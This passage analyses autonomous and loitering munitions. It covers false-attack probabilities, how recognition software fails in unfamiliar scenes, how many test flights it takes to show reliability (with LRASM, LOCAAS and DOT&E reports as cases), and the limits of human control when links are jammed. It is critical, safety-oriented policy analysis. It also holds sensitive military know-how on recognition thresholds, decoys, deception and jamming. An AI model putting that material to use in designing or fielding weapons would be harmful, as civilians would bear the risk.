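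These researchers were mainly counting wasted munitions. Their models treat civilian vehicles, decoys and objects of little military value alike, as "false targets". But Kish (2005) opens *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* by imagining the headlines after an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus. Kish then describes a hypothetical commander who wants more than a 50% chance of attacking the target and less than a 30% chance of attacking a false target. In this example, no setting achieves both, even with five warheads.

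The setting in question is the recognition threshold, much like the minimum confidence score described earlier. A stricter threshold rejects more look-alikes and also misses more targets. Kish and colleagues work an example with one target and an average of 25 look-alikes:

- The threshold that gives the most correct attacks recognises 72% of targets. The munition then makes a correct attack in 53.5% of searches and a false one in 31.8%.
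- If planners cap false attacks at 20%, the software recognises only 56% of targets, and correct attacks fall to 48.3%.

Preventing 12 false attacks in every 100 searches means losing 5 correct ones. The share of searches that end without an attack rises from 15% to 32%.

Tightening the threshold slightly from the setting that gives the most correct attacks reduces false attacks straight away but loses almost no correct ones, because the curve of correct attacks is flat at its peak. A commander who sets the threshold purely to maximise correct attacks will therefore always accept some false attacks that could have been avoided with almost no loss of correct ones. Further tightening loses more correct attacks. In another of the paper's examples, with five targets and 50 look-alikes on average, cutting false attacks from 16% to 10% lowers correct attacks by 8 percentage points.

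Searching a smaller area sometimes works much better than setting a stricter threshold. Kish and colleagues consider a target whose position is uncertain by about half a kilometre in each direction, while the munition searches out to five kilometres, among nearly 400 look-alikes. (They don't specify the unit of distance, but Kish uses kilometres.) A single fixed threshold that keeps false attacks under 20% has to be so strict that the munition attacks the target in only 5.7% of searches. Using a one-kilometre radius in the same equations, with 70% of targets recognised, gives 54% correct attacks and 19% false ones.

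The paper also gives a mathematical basis for lowering the standard for attack as the flight runs out. If false attacks are not capped and the target's location is unknown, the threshold that maximises the chance of hitting a real target loosens steadily, ending in what Kish and colleagues call a "go for broke" tactic. The gain is too small to justify this, since in that example varying the threshold improves the chance of a correct attack by at most 3.4% over the best fixed one. As planners tighten the cap on false attacks, the best schedule also approaches a constant threshold.

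#### A second opinion

Jacques compares two munitions that attack independently with a pair in which the second must confirm the first's target. If the warhead is reliable and five false acceptances are expected per 100 square kilometres, confirmation raises the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%. With a tenth as many false acceptances, it lowers the chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejects a real target.

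Those figures assume that the two munitions make mistakes independently, which Jacques warns is not strictly true. In a separate example, the software wrongly accepts 10% of non-targets on average, but it accepts some kinds more often than others. If one munition has accepted a non-target, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5%. Real munitions with identical software may make the same mistake far more often.

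Gillen tested a different kind of cooperation, in which munitions fly to help attack a target that another munition has found. This made up for weak warheads but not for a high false-attack rate, because if the first munition mistakes a bus for a launcher, the others join the attack on the bus.

### LOCAAS

Gillen's simulation used a model that Lockheed Martin had built for the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a 45-kilogram munition for the US Air Force. LOCAAS could search for up to half an hour with a laser radar, compare the shapes it found with stored ones and attack the highest-priority match. The Air Force eventually cancelled the programme.

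According to a programme slide published as the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Targets*, four LOCAAS could search up to 100 square nautical miles, or about 86 square kilometres each, and "minimize collateral damage". At the false-acceptance rate in the launcher example, each munition would accept 1.7 civilian vehicles over a full search. Reducing that to 0.1 would require a rate about 17 times lower.

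The maker reported that the tests went well. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that an early, unpowered version picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks. Lockheed Martin (2003) described a powered flight in which the munition found the valid target among several "confuser" vehicles and photographed it with a camera fitted in place of the warhead.

These results are evidence that the seeker could tell some vehicles apart, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform over a large area full of traffic. If there were five confusers and the software had a 1% chance of accepting each, it would reject all five and pass the test 95% of the time. The same software would make a false attack in about half of all searches among 200 trucks.

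According to *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, a page on a reference site about American weapons, Lockheed Martin later added a two-way satellite link so that an operator could take part, because a fully autonomous attack would be undesirable in many tactical situations. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a successful flight with an operator in the loop, in which the munition searched a planned area and reported the targets it identified. It isn't clear that worries about false attacks contributed to the cancellation.

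### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is useful for seeing which changes matter most. Its percentages are much less reliable, because a battlefield breaks most of its assumptions.

Clustered errors change the odds. Suppose the 200 civilian vehicles come in 20 groups of ten identical ones, and the software accepts either a whole group or none of it, with a 1% chance for each group. F is still 2 on average, but the chance of a false attack falls from 51% to about 16%. The risk is lower for a single search, but in a town where the software mistakes the local buses for targets, every munition that arrives is likely to make a false attack, while trials in other towns would show almost none.

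Vehicles also move, but Kish's models assume stationary objects and planners who know how densely they are spread. If families flee the fighting and the number of civilian vehicles triples, the chance of a false attack rises to 77%. If the two launchers leave before the munition arrives, the chance rises to 86%, because no real target is left for it to attack first. A munition sent on old intelligence is therefore more dangerous to civilians than one sent on fresh intelligence, even if nothing about the civilians has changed.

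Deception has a similar effect. If the enemy hides its launchers well enough to halve the chance of recognising them, T drops to 0.9 and false attacks rise to 65%. Decoys raise F instead. The formula counts a strike on an inflatable launcher as a false attack even though it may hurt nobody, so its percentage is not the chance of killing a civilian.

### Recognition in unfamiliar places

The 0.9 and 0.01 in the example are meant to describe how the software performs on the day of the attack. But developers measure such numbers on images collected beforehand, and the numbers can be badly wrong in other conditions.

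Some of the best public measurements of how accurately software recognises vehicles come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture of the ground as an aircraft moves. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a set of these images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. When the training and test images came from similar conditions, the best method named the right type 96.4% of the time. When researchers trained the software on open sandstone and bare soil and tested it in a city, a factory and a woodland, the best method was right 33.6% of the time. When they trained it at one downward viewing angle and tested it at steeper ones, the best result was 43.1%.

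Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every radar image, leaving the recognition software only the surrounding ground. It still identified the correct vehicle 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, because it had partly learned which vehicle had stood where. This made it less accurate in new places. Accuracy fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. It rose to 30.8% in new scenes when Shaya blanked out the surroundings instead, for both training and testing. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

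A rough calculation shows how this could change the odds. Suppose a munition is looking for one of the 40 types, with two vehicles of that type present on average and 200 of other types nearby. Suppose wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 39 types. With 96.8% accuracy, the formula gives about a 7% chance of a false attack. With 22.8% accuracy, it gives 89%. The 89% is not a forecast, because real mistakes would not spread evenly and a weapon could refuse to act on low scores. Military developers also have private data and other kinds of seeker. Still, *ATRNet-STAR* found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists coping with unseen conditions and deliberate interference among the requirements for a recognition system.

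Gaps in the training images cause a worse problem. Shaya trained the software on 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and on another ten from only one, then tested all 40 at the angle missing for those ten. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the software named the ten types correctly only 9% of the time and gave 89.5% of their images the name of one of the other 30 types. It named those 30 correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user could easily have thought it worked fairly well at that angle.

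Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether requiring a high minimum score would have prevented them. The software also had no option to label a vehicle "unknown". A weapon with that option might do better, provided its designers had tested it on vehicles missing from its library.

Shaya suggests a precaution that doesn't require better software. The viewing angle is usually known, so the system can compare it with the angles of the nearest stored images of each vehicle type and pass the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. A munition with no data link can't do this, so its designers would have to make it hold off instead and accept that it will sometimes fly past a real launcher.

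## Can testing show that such a weapon is reliable enough?

Fairly few tests can be enough to show that a weapon is unreliable. To show with reasonable confidence that it attacks the wrong target less than once in a hundred flights, testers need about 300 flights with no false attacks. Several American missile programmes have fired only three to thirty live shots. Armies therefore rely heavily on substitutes, such as carrying the seeker on an aircraft or running simulations. The value of these substitutes depends on how carefully testers have compared them with the real weapon.

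### What testers are checking

Verification checks a weapon against its specification. If the specification for the river-crossing munition requires it to recognise nine launchers in ten and never attack outside the box, testers can verify both requirements with stored images and flights over a test range.

Validation checks whether the specification itself is right. If it omits burnt-out launchers, the munition could meet the specification in full and still use its warhead on a wreck beside a clinic.

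In operational testing, ordinary crews use the finished weapon in conditions as close to war as a range allows. This can catch faults in how parts work together, even when each part works well alone, such as the wrong software load in the Golden Horde bombs.

People also confuse two meanings of "reliable", that a weapon works mechanically and that it avoids attacking the wrong target. A missile whose engine stops over the sea is unreliable in the first sense but hasn't made a false attack, whereas one that flies perfectly into a freighter has. Most published test results cover engines, fuzes and hits, so they are weak evidence of whether a weapon would avoid attacking the freighter.

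### How many clean trials are enough?

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest p they can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
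|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, but it overstates that limit when there are very few trials. For seven trials it gives 43%. If one trial fails, testers need 93 trials instead of 59 to support a limit of 5%.

The US Air Force paid $3.24 million for each LRASM anti-ship missile in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Shoots Four LRASMs in ‘Graduation Exercise’*. At that price, 59 shots would cost about $191 million, more than twice what the service spent on the 27 missiles it bought that year. Three hundred shots would cost nearly $1 billion and use up more than half of the 549 missiles the service planned to buy through fiscal 2029.

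Real programmes conduct far fewer test shots. The Naval Strike Missile, a Norwegian anti-ship missile that the US Navy has adopted, made three live test flights in fiscal 2021. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) stopped overseeing the missile's operational testing in July 2025 and will not assess its effectiveness, according to the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). AARGM-ER, a new anti-radar missile, had three test shots in fiscal 2025, and FlightGlobal reports that only one succeeded.

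JASSM, the land-attack cruise missile from which LRASM derives, had more test launches. Testers launched 15 in its initial operational test, and DOT&E counted seven successes, six failures and two missions left unscored because of test or range problems. In *Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM)*, DOT&E judged the missile effective but operationally unsuitable, with a mission reliability of about 50%. Even this larger test left reliability very uncertain, because six failures in 13 scored missions are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 19% to 75%.

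Small tests are still useful because they catch bad weapons. If a missile fails 30% of the time, seven shots have a 92% chance of including at least one failure. But missiles that fail 2% or 5% of the time would both probably succeed in all seven shots, so testers couldn't tell them apart, although the difference could matter a lot to people near the target.

#### Cheaper trials

Recognition can be tested without destroying a missile. In a captive-carry test, an aircraft carries the seeker past possible targets and brings it back. DOT&E reported that the US Navy tested LRASM's avionics with an infrared seeker on a helicopter in fiscal 2016. One afternoon of such flights could give a seeker hundreds of looks at trucks or ships.

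But the formula assumes independent trials, and hundreds of passes over the same few vehicles are not independent. Suppose the software either always or never mistakes a particular truck for a launcher. Then 300 passes over ten trucks amount to only ten trials, and if the software makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its error rate is 26%, not 1%.

In the earlier example, a munition searches among 200 civilian vehicles. To keep the chance of a false attack below about 5% per search when no real launcher is present, its software may wrongly accept no more than one vehicle in 4,000. To support that limit, testers would have to show the software about 12,000 different vehicles without a mistake. They would need nearly as many if they flew 59 complete searches, each past 200 new vehicles. Counting vehicles instead of missions therefore saves only the purchase of 59 munitions, since a captive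 seeker can view the vehicles.

### How lists multiply the cases

Planners can rank five target types in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If they may also leave types off, they can make 325 different lists.

The surroundings multiply the number of cases. Three kinds of weather, decoys present or absent, three densities of civilian traffic, and a data link that is working or lost make 36 situations for each order, or 4,320 cases for the full lists alone. Flying 59 clean trials in every case would take about 255,000 flights.

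Testers don't need to fly every combination. Ranking is ordinary computation, so a desktop computer can run all 120 orders on invented detections in seconds. Recognition shouldn't depend on the order, so testers can measure it separately for each type. The remaining conditions, fog, decoys and traffic, are expensive to test because testers have to find or create them. For these, DOT&E recommends design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing the combinations that reveal the most from a few trials.

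Splitting the problem up like this works only if the parts don't affect each other. If a weapon accepts weaker evidence late in its flight, recognition depends on time, and if it searches again after losing a truck, it may approach the next candidate from an angle nobody tested. Testing must therefore include some whole flights with long target lists. Shortening the list helps more than one might expect, since three target types can be ranked in only six ways.

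### What simulation adds

Testers can simulate the weapon in a crowded strait with its navigation jammed and its first target sunk, and repeat this ten thousand times in a night. DOT&E thinks the Pentagon has no alternative to simulation, because live testing across every combat scenario "is simply not feasible". The office also wants testers to continuously verify and validate every simulation and to accredit it, meaning officially accept it for a particular use.

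Test statistics can mislead badly if the simulation is inaccurate. Ten thousand runs without a failure in a simulated strait support an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate, but only for the simulated weapon in those simulated conditions. If the programmers gave every ferry the wrong radar echo, all ten thousand runs contain the same mistake.

Counting hits is a poor way to check a simulation. If one simulation predicts that 95% of shots will hit and another predicts 80%, seven hits out of seven would be unsurprising under the first and would still happen 21% of the time under the second. Comparing details, such as when the seeker first detected the ship and which way the missile turned, is much better because one flight yields thousands of measurements. The Navy flew LRASMs on 15 August and 23 September 2022 partly to collect this sort of data, according to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface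 Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*.

Live flights also check a simulation only in the conditions they cover. If every live shot takes place in good weather with no jamming, the simulation's results for jammed scenarios remain unverified, even if its other results match the flights well.

DOT&E sometimes refuses to rely on a simulation. In a test of an Army air-defence radar, it judged the simulation's accreditation invalid, so the test provided no information about how well the radar would work against tactical ballistic missiles. In fiscal 2025 the office rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes hadn't set aside enough resources to validate their simulations.

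### LRASM's record

LRASM is a useful case because DOT&E has reported on it almost every year. US fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025.

| Fiscal year | Version | Missiles in free flight | What DOT&E reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 | A salvo of seven | Harder than earlier tests; results classified |
| 2024 | 1.1 | A salvo of four, then one with a live warhead | Can hit a target in benign conditions; lethality data missing |
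| 2022 | 1.1 | Two test events | Data for checking the simulation |
| 2019 | 1.0 | Two single shots and a pair | Partially successful; two hardware failures |
| 2018 | 1.0 | Four single shots and two pairs | All launched from a B-1B bomber |

In March 2025 Navy F/A-18s fired seven missiles at a moving target at sea. DOT&E called the scenario more realistic and demanding than earlier ones, but said the missile flights so far had taken place in benign weather and threat conditions. It did not publish how many missiles hit. At the end of the fiscal year it had too little data to judge whether LRASM 1.1 was effective, and the Navy had not finished validating and accrediting the simulation. DOT&E expected to complete a classified report in fiscal 2026, so the next public summary will probably be short.

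The March 2024 salvo showed that the missile could hit a target under benign conditions. In July 2024 the Navy fired one with a live warhead to measure the damage, but DOT&E reported that instrument problems prevented the Navy from collecting the data. The Navy had not replaced that test by the end of fiscal 2025.

By then LRASM 1.1 had been in service for almost two years. In early 2023, according to DOT&E, the Navy decided to field it without the operational test scheduled for that year, and did so in November. DOT&E had earlier reported that the programme office had mitigated the two hardware failures of fiscal 2019. The simulation has been a concern for even longer. In August 2017 the test office approved the Navy's flight plan but told the Navy to produce a detailed plan for accrediting the simulation.

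These accounts cover at least 14 free-flying missiles of version 1.1. Even if all 14 had succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 19%. Missiles in a salvo share the same weather, target and mission data, so it may be fairer to count the five test events instead, which would raise the limit to 45%.

That is a limit on failures of any kind, in conditions like those of the tests. There is less public evidence about false attacks. The accounts of the 2024 and 2025 flights mention no neutral ship near the target, so an outsider can't tell whether the missile would have rejected the *Jag Vivek* as a target. The classified work may well cover this. DOT&E said in an earlier report that the live flights were meant to validate a simulation that would then be used to judge the missile across the full range of conditions. If so, the unfinished simulation matters more than the small number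 of shots.

LRASM is not unusual. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations across all kinds of military system in fiscal 2025, close to the average of the previous nine years. It marked the others down for reasons that included early fielding without operational tests, inadequate simulations and test articles that differed from what troops received.

### The GAO study of October 2026

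The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy on 14 October 2026. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four said their requirements did not align with the policy's principles.

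Only some of the projects examined in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* concern weapons. The projects range from automatic target recognition to surveillance and help with tactical decisions, and the published counts don't separate them. The ten projects were also hand-picked from the 378 AI uses the Pentagon reported, so they are not a random sample. The survey therefore doesn't show that six in ten AI weapons are risky, or that any particular missile is.

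Reporting a risk can also be a sign of competent testing. The four officials who reported none may have safer projects or less thorough testers. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, although some of the projects were at an early stage and some officials answered "don't know" rather than "no". A recognition system can become less accurate when the enemy repaints its trucks, and someone has to monitor it to notice the change.

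Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 planned efforts on responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026, and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. These department-wide figures are evidence of thin oversight, but they are not evidence that the weapons are faulty.

### Testing again after a change

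If developers retrain the recognition software, 59 successful flights of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The same is true if they add a target profile to the library, because this can change how the weapon treats objects it used to reject. Testers therefore need to recheck the old look-alikes as well as test the new target.

Repeating the live shots after every update would be impractical for a weapon that gets new software each month. A cheaper way is to run recorded seeker data through the old and new versions and have people examine every object the two treat differently. This finds many new errors quickly, but a weapon that makes a different choice flies a different path, where its seeker would detect things the recording doesn't contain. Developers who use the same recordings every month will also end up fitting the software to them, so testers should withhold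 some fresh scenes from the developers.

Large changes still need flights. The longer-range LRASM C-3 will also have an improved library of targets. The Navy aimed to have it ready for early use by September 2026, but a year before that it was still drafting the main test plan. For PrSM, an Army surface-to-surface missile, DOT&E recommended test shots with realistic countermeasures and the latest software, and more money so that reliability testing could reach statistical confidence. (A substantial change may also send an autonomous weapon back through the approval steps in Directive 3000.09.)

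#### Checking the list itself

No number of test shots would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because the missiles flew to the targets planners had given them. Mission data therefore need to be tested separately each time someone loads them.

Software can do some of the clerical checks, such as confirming that the file on the weapon is the one the commander approved, that every coordinate lies inside the permitted area, and that no entry is older than a set limit. Planners can also simulate the mission with the top target missing, then with the top two missing, to see where the weapon goes. For a list of three places and a fallback, this takes a few minutes and forces someone to look at the fallback.

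It is harder to establish whether entries on the target list are still correctly labelled. Auditors can check a large sample, though, because checking an entry doesn't use up a missile. About 3,000 randomly chosen entries with no error would support an upper limit of one wrong entry in a thousand. At that limit, a force striking 1,000 targets in a day, as American forces did at the start of the Iran war, would still expect to strike about one wrongly labelled target. The auditors would have to use recent images and other up-to-date sources, because a school with an old military label would pass a check against the database the list came from.

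#### Recordings

After a wrong strike, investigators need to know which targets the weapon was given, which software it carried, what its seeker detected and why it switched targets. An army can store the target list and software version at launch. The seeker's last images are harder to save, especially if an enemy is jamming the data link. Recording can fail even on a test range with a crew dedicated to collecting the data, as it did in the LRASM shot of July 2024.

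Good combat records would improve testing too. Combat involves decoys, smoke and frightened drivers that no test range can reproduce, and testers could compare records of these conditions with their simulations. They would need records of flights that went wrong or ended without a strike, not just the strike videos that units publish.

### The case for fielding sooner

Delaying a weapon for more testing can also harm people. LRASM began with an urgent request from the Pacific Fleet in 2008, and if the Navy had waited for the final test report, its crews would have gone without the missile for years longer. An older weapon may also be worse at telling ships apart. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued more generally in January 2026 that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". MeriTalk reports that an October letter on Project Agincourt, Hegseth's initiative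 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, said competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity.

Testing weapons in combat can help developers keep up when both sides change their equipment every few weeks, but it can miss false attacks. Units notice when a drone fails to destroy a tank, but they are much less likely to learn that it destroyed a milk lorry 40 kilometres behind the front. A system could therefore be kept in service because of its hits while nobody counts its false attacks. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in June that weakening the safeguards and reviews risks friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing them. Allies might then close their bases to American forces, which would cause more delay than a test programme.

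Testing doesn't always slow development, either. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes another GAO study, which found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers early and testing repeatedly throughout development. GAO made 13 recommendations along those lines, and the Pentagon agreed fully with seven. Early testing can catch a fault in the ranking rules before anyone has built the missile, when the fault is still cheap to fix.

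The argument for haste is strongest when civilians are safe largely because of where the weapon is used. Fourteen test shots may be enough to justify firing an anti-ship missile at a fleet in an empty stretch of ocean during a major war, but they would be weak grounds for letting a munition search for trucks on a road out of a city. An army in a hurry could field a weapon for fixed locations first, and permit searches by target type only in places like those where testers have seen it avoid civilian vehicles such as buses.

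## How much can people control after launch?

After launch, people can control a weapon only as far as the radio link, the sensor image, the remaining time and the operator's attention allow, and an enemy can cut the link. Planners have to decide everything else before launch.

Before launch, operators can set the types of target, the area, the time limit, the number of weapons and the fallback action. These limits need no radio, so they still apply if someone jams the data link. A smaller area also lowers the odds of a false attack, and the number of weapons limits the harm, since two munitions can make at most two false attacks however bad their software is. But if a school bus breaks down beside the targeted launcher ten minutes after launch, only someone with control in flight can respond, because the settings were fixed beforehand.

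### What an operator can do in flight

| Form of control | What it needs | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Video or reports from the weapon | The operator no longer knows what the weapon is doing |
| Approving an attack | A good enough picture, a link in both directions, time to judge | No attack, unless a loaded rule allows one |
| Redirecting | A new target that somebody has checked, a link to the weapon | The weapon keeps its old target |
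| Calling off an attack | Everything approval needs, and someone who notices the problem in time | The attack goes ahead |

An advertised ability to "wave off" a strike is much weaker protection than a requirement to approve one, though the two can look much the same on the operator's screen. If the operator does not respond, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that the operator can only call off will, whether the operator agrees with the strike, is looking at another screen or has lost the link.

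The British advocacy group Article 36 (2016) listed accurate information and the potential for timely intervention among the key elements of human control, but both are hard to provide.

A munition's camera with a 20-degree field of view shows the operator a strip about 350 metres wide from a kilometre away, but only 70 metres wide from 200 metres. As the munition dives towards a truck, the operator sees the truck more clearly, but the houses around it drop out of the picture, so it becomes harder to see who is nearby.

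Operators also have little time to stop an attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, puts the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response at anything from milliseconds to minutes. A munition that dives at 50 metres a second from a kilometre away takes 20 seconds to hit. If the signal takes one second each way and the operator needs ten seconds to judge the picture, an order to stop arrives eight seconds before impact. If the signal takes five seconds each way, the order arrives at the moment of impact.

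The more weapons an operator supervises, the less attention each one gets. The Polish maker WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once, according to Bode and Watts. If each of the ten proposes one target at a random moment within ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each, the chance that at least two proposals come within 30 seconds of each other is over 99%. With three munitions, it is 27%. When proposals overlap, a weapon that needs approval would have to wait and might lose the target, while one that attacks unless someone objects would attack without review.

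Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which requires one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer. Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people, far more than WB Group's figure of one. No army will assign that many people to ten cheap munitions, so the formula is more useful as a warning about understaffing than as a staffing plan.

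### When the link drops

While a munition circles near the river crossing, an operator can watch it and call off any attack. If a jammer cuts the link, the weapon becomes unsupervised, even though its software has not changed. It may attack the same truck at the same minute as it would have anyway, but nobody can stop it.

Boulanin and colleagues warn that an enemy can force this change, so users have to plan for it. The Pentagon's current directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

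Links also tend to fail near the end of an attack. UNIAN reports that Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of jamming and partly because of the design of many drones. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the link without any enemy action by pointing the antenna away from the satellite.

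What the drone does next depends on its programming. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how some fly on and others turn back. Designers have roughly three rules to choose from.

| Rule for a lost link | What a person has decided | Main danger to bystanders | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | That the weapon may not attack unsupervised | A crash, or an armed flight home | An attack lost whenever the link fails |
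| Continue to the assigned target | Which object to attack | People who have come near the target since | Small, if the weapon can keep track of the target |
| Search freely | A description, an area and a time limit | Anyone whose vehicle resembles the target | Munitions wasted on false targets |

Aborting when jammed is usually safest for civilians, but it would let a jammer protect every vehicle nearby, so armies at war have a strong reason to reject that option.

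The common compromise in Ukraine is to let the weapon continue its attack if the link fails. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes target lock as covering the last seconds of flight, after a person has marked the target. A pedestrian walks only about seven metres in five seconds, so the scene around a marked truck changes little. But the same rule could also cover a link that fails ten minutes before impact, which is long enough for a truck at 30 kilometres an hour to drive five kilometres and park at a clinic. A reasonable version of the rule would set a short time limit and make the weapon abort if it loses sight of the target, since it might otherwise pick up a similar truck.

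When a munition searches freely, its operator chooses a description of a target rather than a specific object. One expert interviewed by UNN expects operators to guide a drone to the target's area first, after which it could search by itself if it lost contact. The expert warns that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops.

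The original 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves after losing communications. They could still continue to a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, so it did not stop the department from approving one that would keep searching for targets.

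Armies can counter jamming without adding autonomy by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the orders and gives off no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. An operator can control such a drone until the end of its flight if the cable holds. But the drone can't fly further than the cable reaches, so cable control doesn't work for cruise missiles or for munitions that circle for hours far behind the front.

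### The SIPRI and ICRC limits

Since supervision can fail, Boulanin and colleagues argue that it can't be the only safeguard. They propose combining three kinds of limit:

- limits on the weapon itself, such as its target types, area, duration, warhead effects and fail-safe behaviour;
- limits on the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with warnings and barriers;
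- limits on how people and the weapon interact, so that a trained user can supervise it, step in and switch it off.

At a SIPRI and ICRC workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts tried such measures on invented missions on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every mission, but the study concludes that most foreseeable uses would need all three. It says the user should make a real decision about each attack and be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in that place, but it gives no number for "reasonably certain".

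The limits can also make up for one another. A weapon may need little supervision while it flies to the area and much more once it starts searching. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, the user should narrow the target types and rely more on fail-safes. According to the study, supervision or direct control is probably necessary in all circumstances for weapons that attack people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. A weapon that attacks only military objects might not need either in some narrow cases.

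Limits on the surroundings are the hardest to apply to these weapons. A navy can warn ships away from its own air defences, but nobody can fence off a road behind enemy lines. Warnings aren't reliable even in friendly waters, as the *Jag Vivek* showed. The study gives the example of landmines, where signs and fences failed to protect civilians well enough and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. An attacker can choose an empty stretch of sea over a busy road, but can do little else to control the surroundings. Because jamming can disrupt supervision, control depends mostly on the limits loaded before launch.

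### What the catalogue of 24 munitions can show

The 2023 study by Bode and Watts is the most detailed public attempt to find out how much control operators of loitering munitions have. It covers 24 weapons from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. Some come from established makers and others from newer ones. Some have been used in combat, while a few, such as Britain's Fire Shadow, never entered service. The study leaves out Iran's Shahed and weapons used by non-state groups.

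Where possible, Bode and Watts started with manufacturers' brochures and defence ministries' publications, then turned to news reports, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian sources. The study also includes case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

Bode and Watts's main finding about where and when force is used is that operators can launch without knowing the exact place or time of the attack. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models in the catalogue can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A 50-kilometre radius encloses about 7,850 square kilometres, and Bode and Watts compare the uncertainty over where a warhead will land with that of inaccurate explosive weapons. This comparison goes too far for most of the catalogue, because an operator who has to approve each strike won't approve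 one just anywhere within range. The comparison fits much better if the link to the operator fails and the weapon searches freely.

The study also found that makers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas. It counts 14 as having anti-personnel "target profiles", but the detailed findings show that these weapons can carry a fragmentation warhead. That is evidence of what a buyer might attack, but it doesn't show that the weapons' software recognises people.

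Most makers promise that operators will confirm targets and be able to call off strikes, but Bode and Watts worry that this control may be "more nominal than meaningful". Advertisements show calm operators at tidy screens, but a soldier who launches a munition from a backpack may be under fire. Many of the weapons also seem to have an unused ability to select and attack targets without approval, which might come into use after a software change or under a desperate commander.

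These are good reasons for concern, but a catalogue of advertised features can't measure how well people supervised an attack. Bode and Watts acknowledge much of this. Makers may exaggerate autonomy to buyers and understate it at the United Nations, and outsiders don't know the rules units follow when using the weapons. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023 that the operator's role in authorising a strike generally can't be verified from open sources. The study's claim that autonomy already appears to have reduced the quality of control is therefore plausible but unproven.

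#### Since 2023

In April 2023, Bode and Watts described direct human control of targeting as a widely accepted principle. That principle looks less secure now. In Ukraine, drones with target lock routinely fly their final seconds unsupervised, and the Molniya drones that investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had no means of receiving orders. The maker of the Switchblade said in early 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today", and the Swedish demonstration followed three years later.

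The pressure to give each operator more weapons has also grown. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes autonomy will let one person run many systems at once, which would help its smaller army against Russia's. But Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian missile and drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. The spread of cable-guided drones shows that a large force will make an effort to keep operators connected to their drones.

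### Approving too easily

A person who approves everything without assessing it only adds a delay. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon is in effect autonomous if its users merely rubber-stamp the machine's choices.

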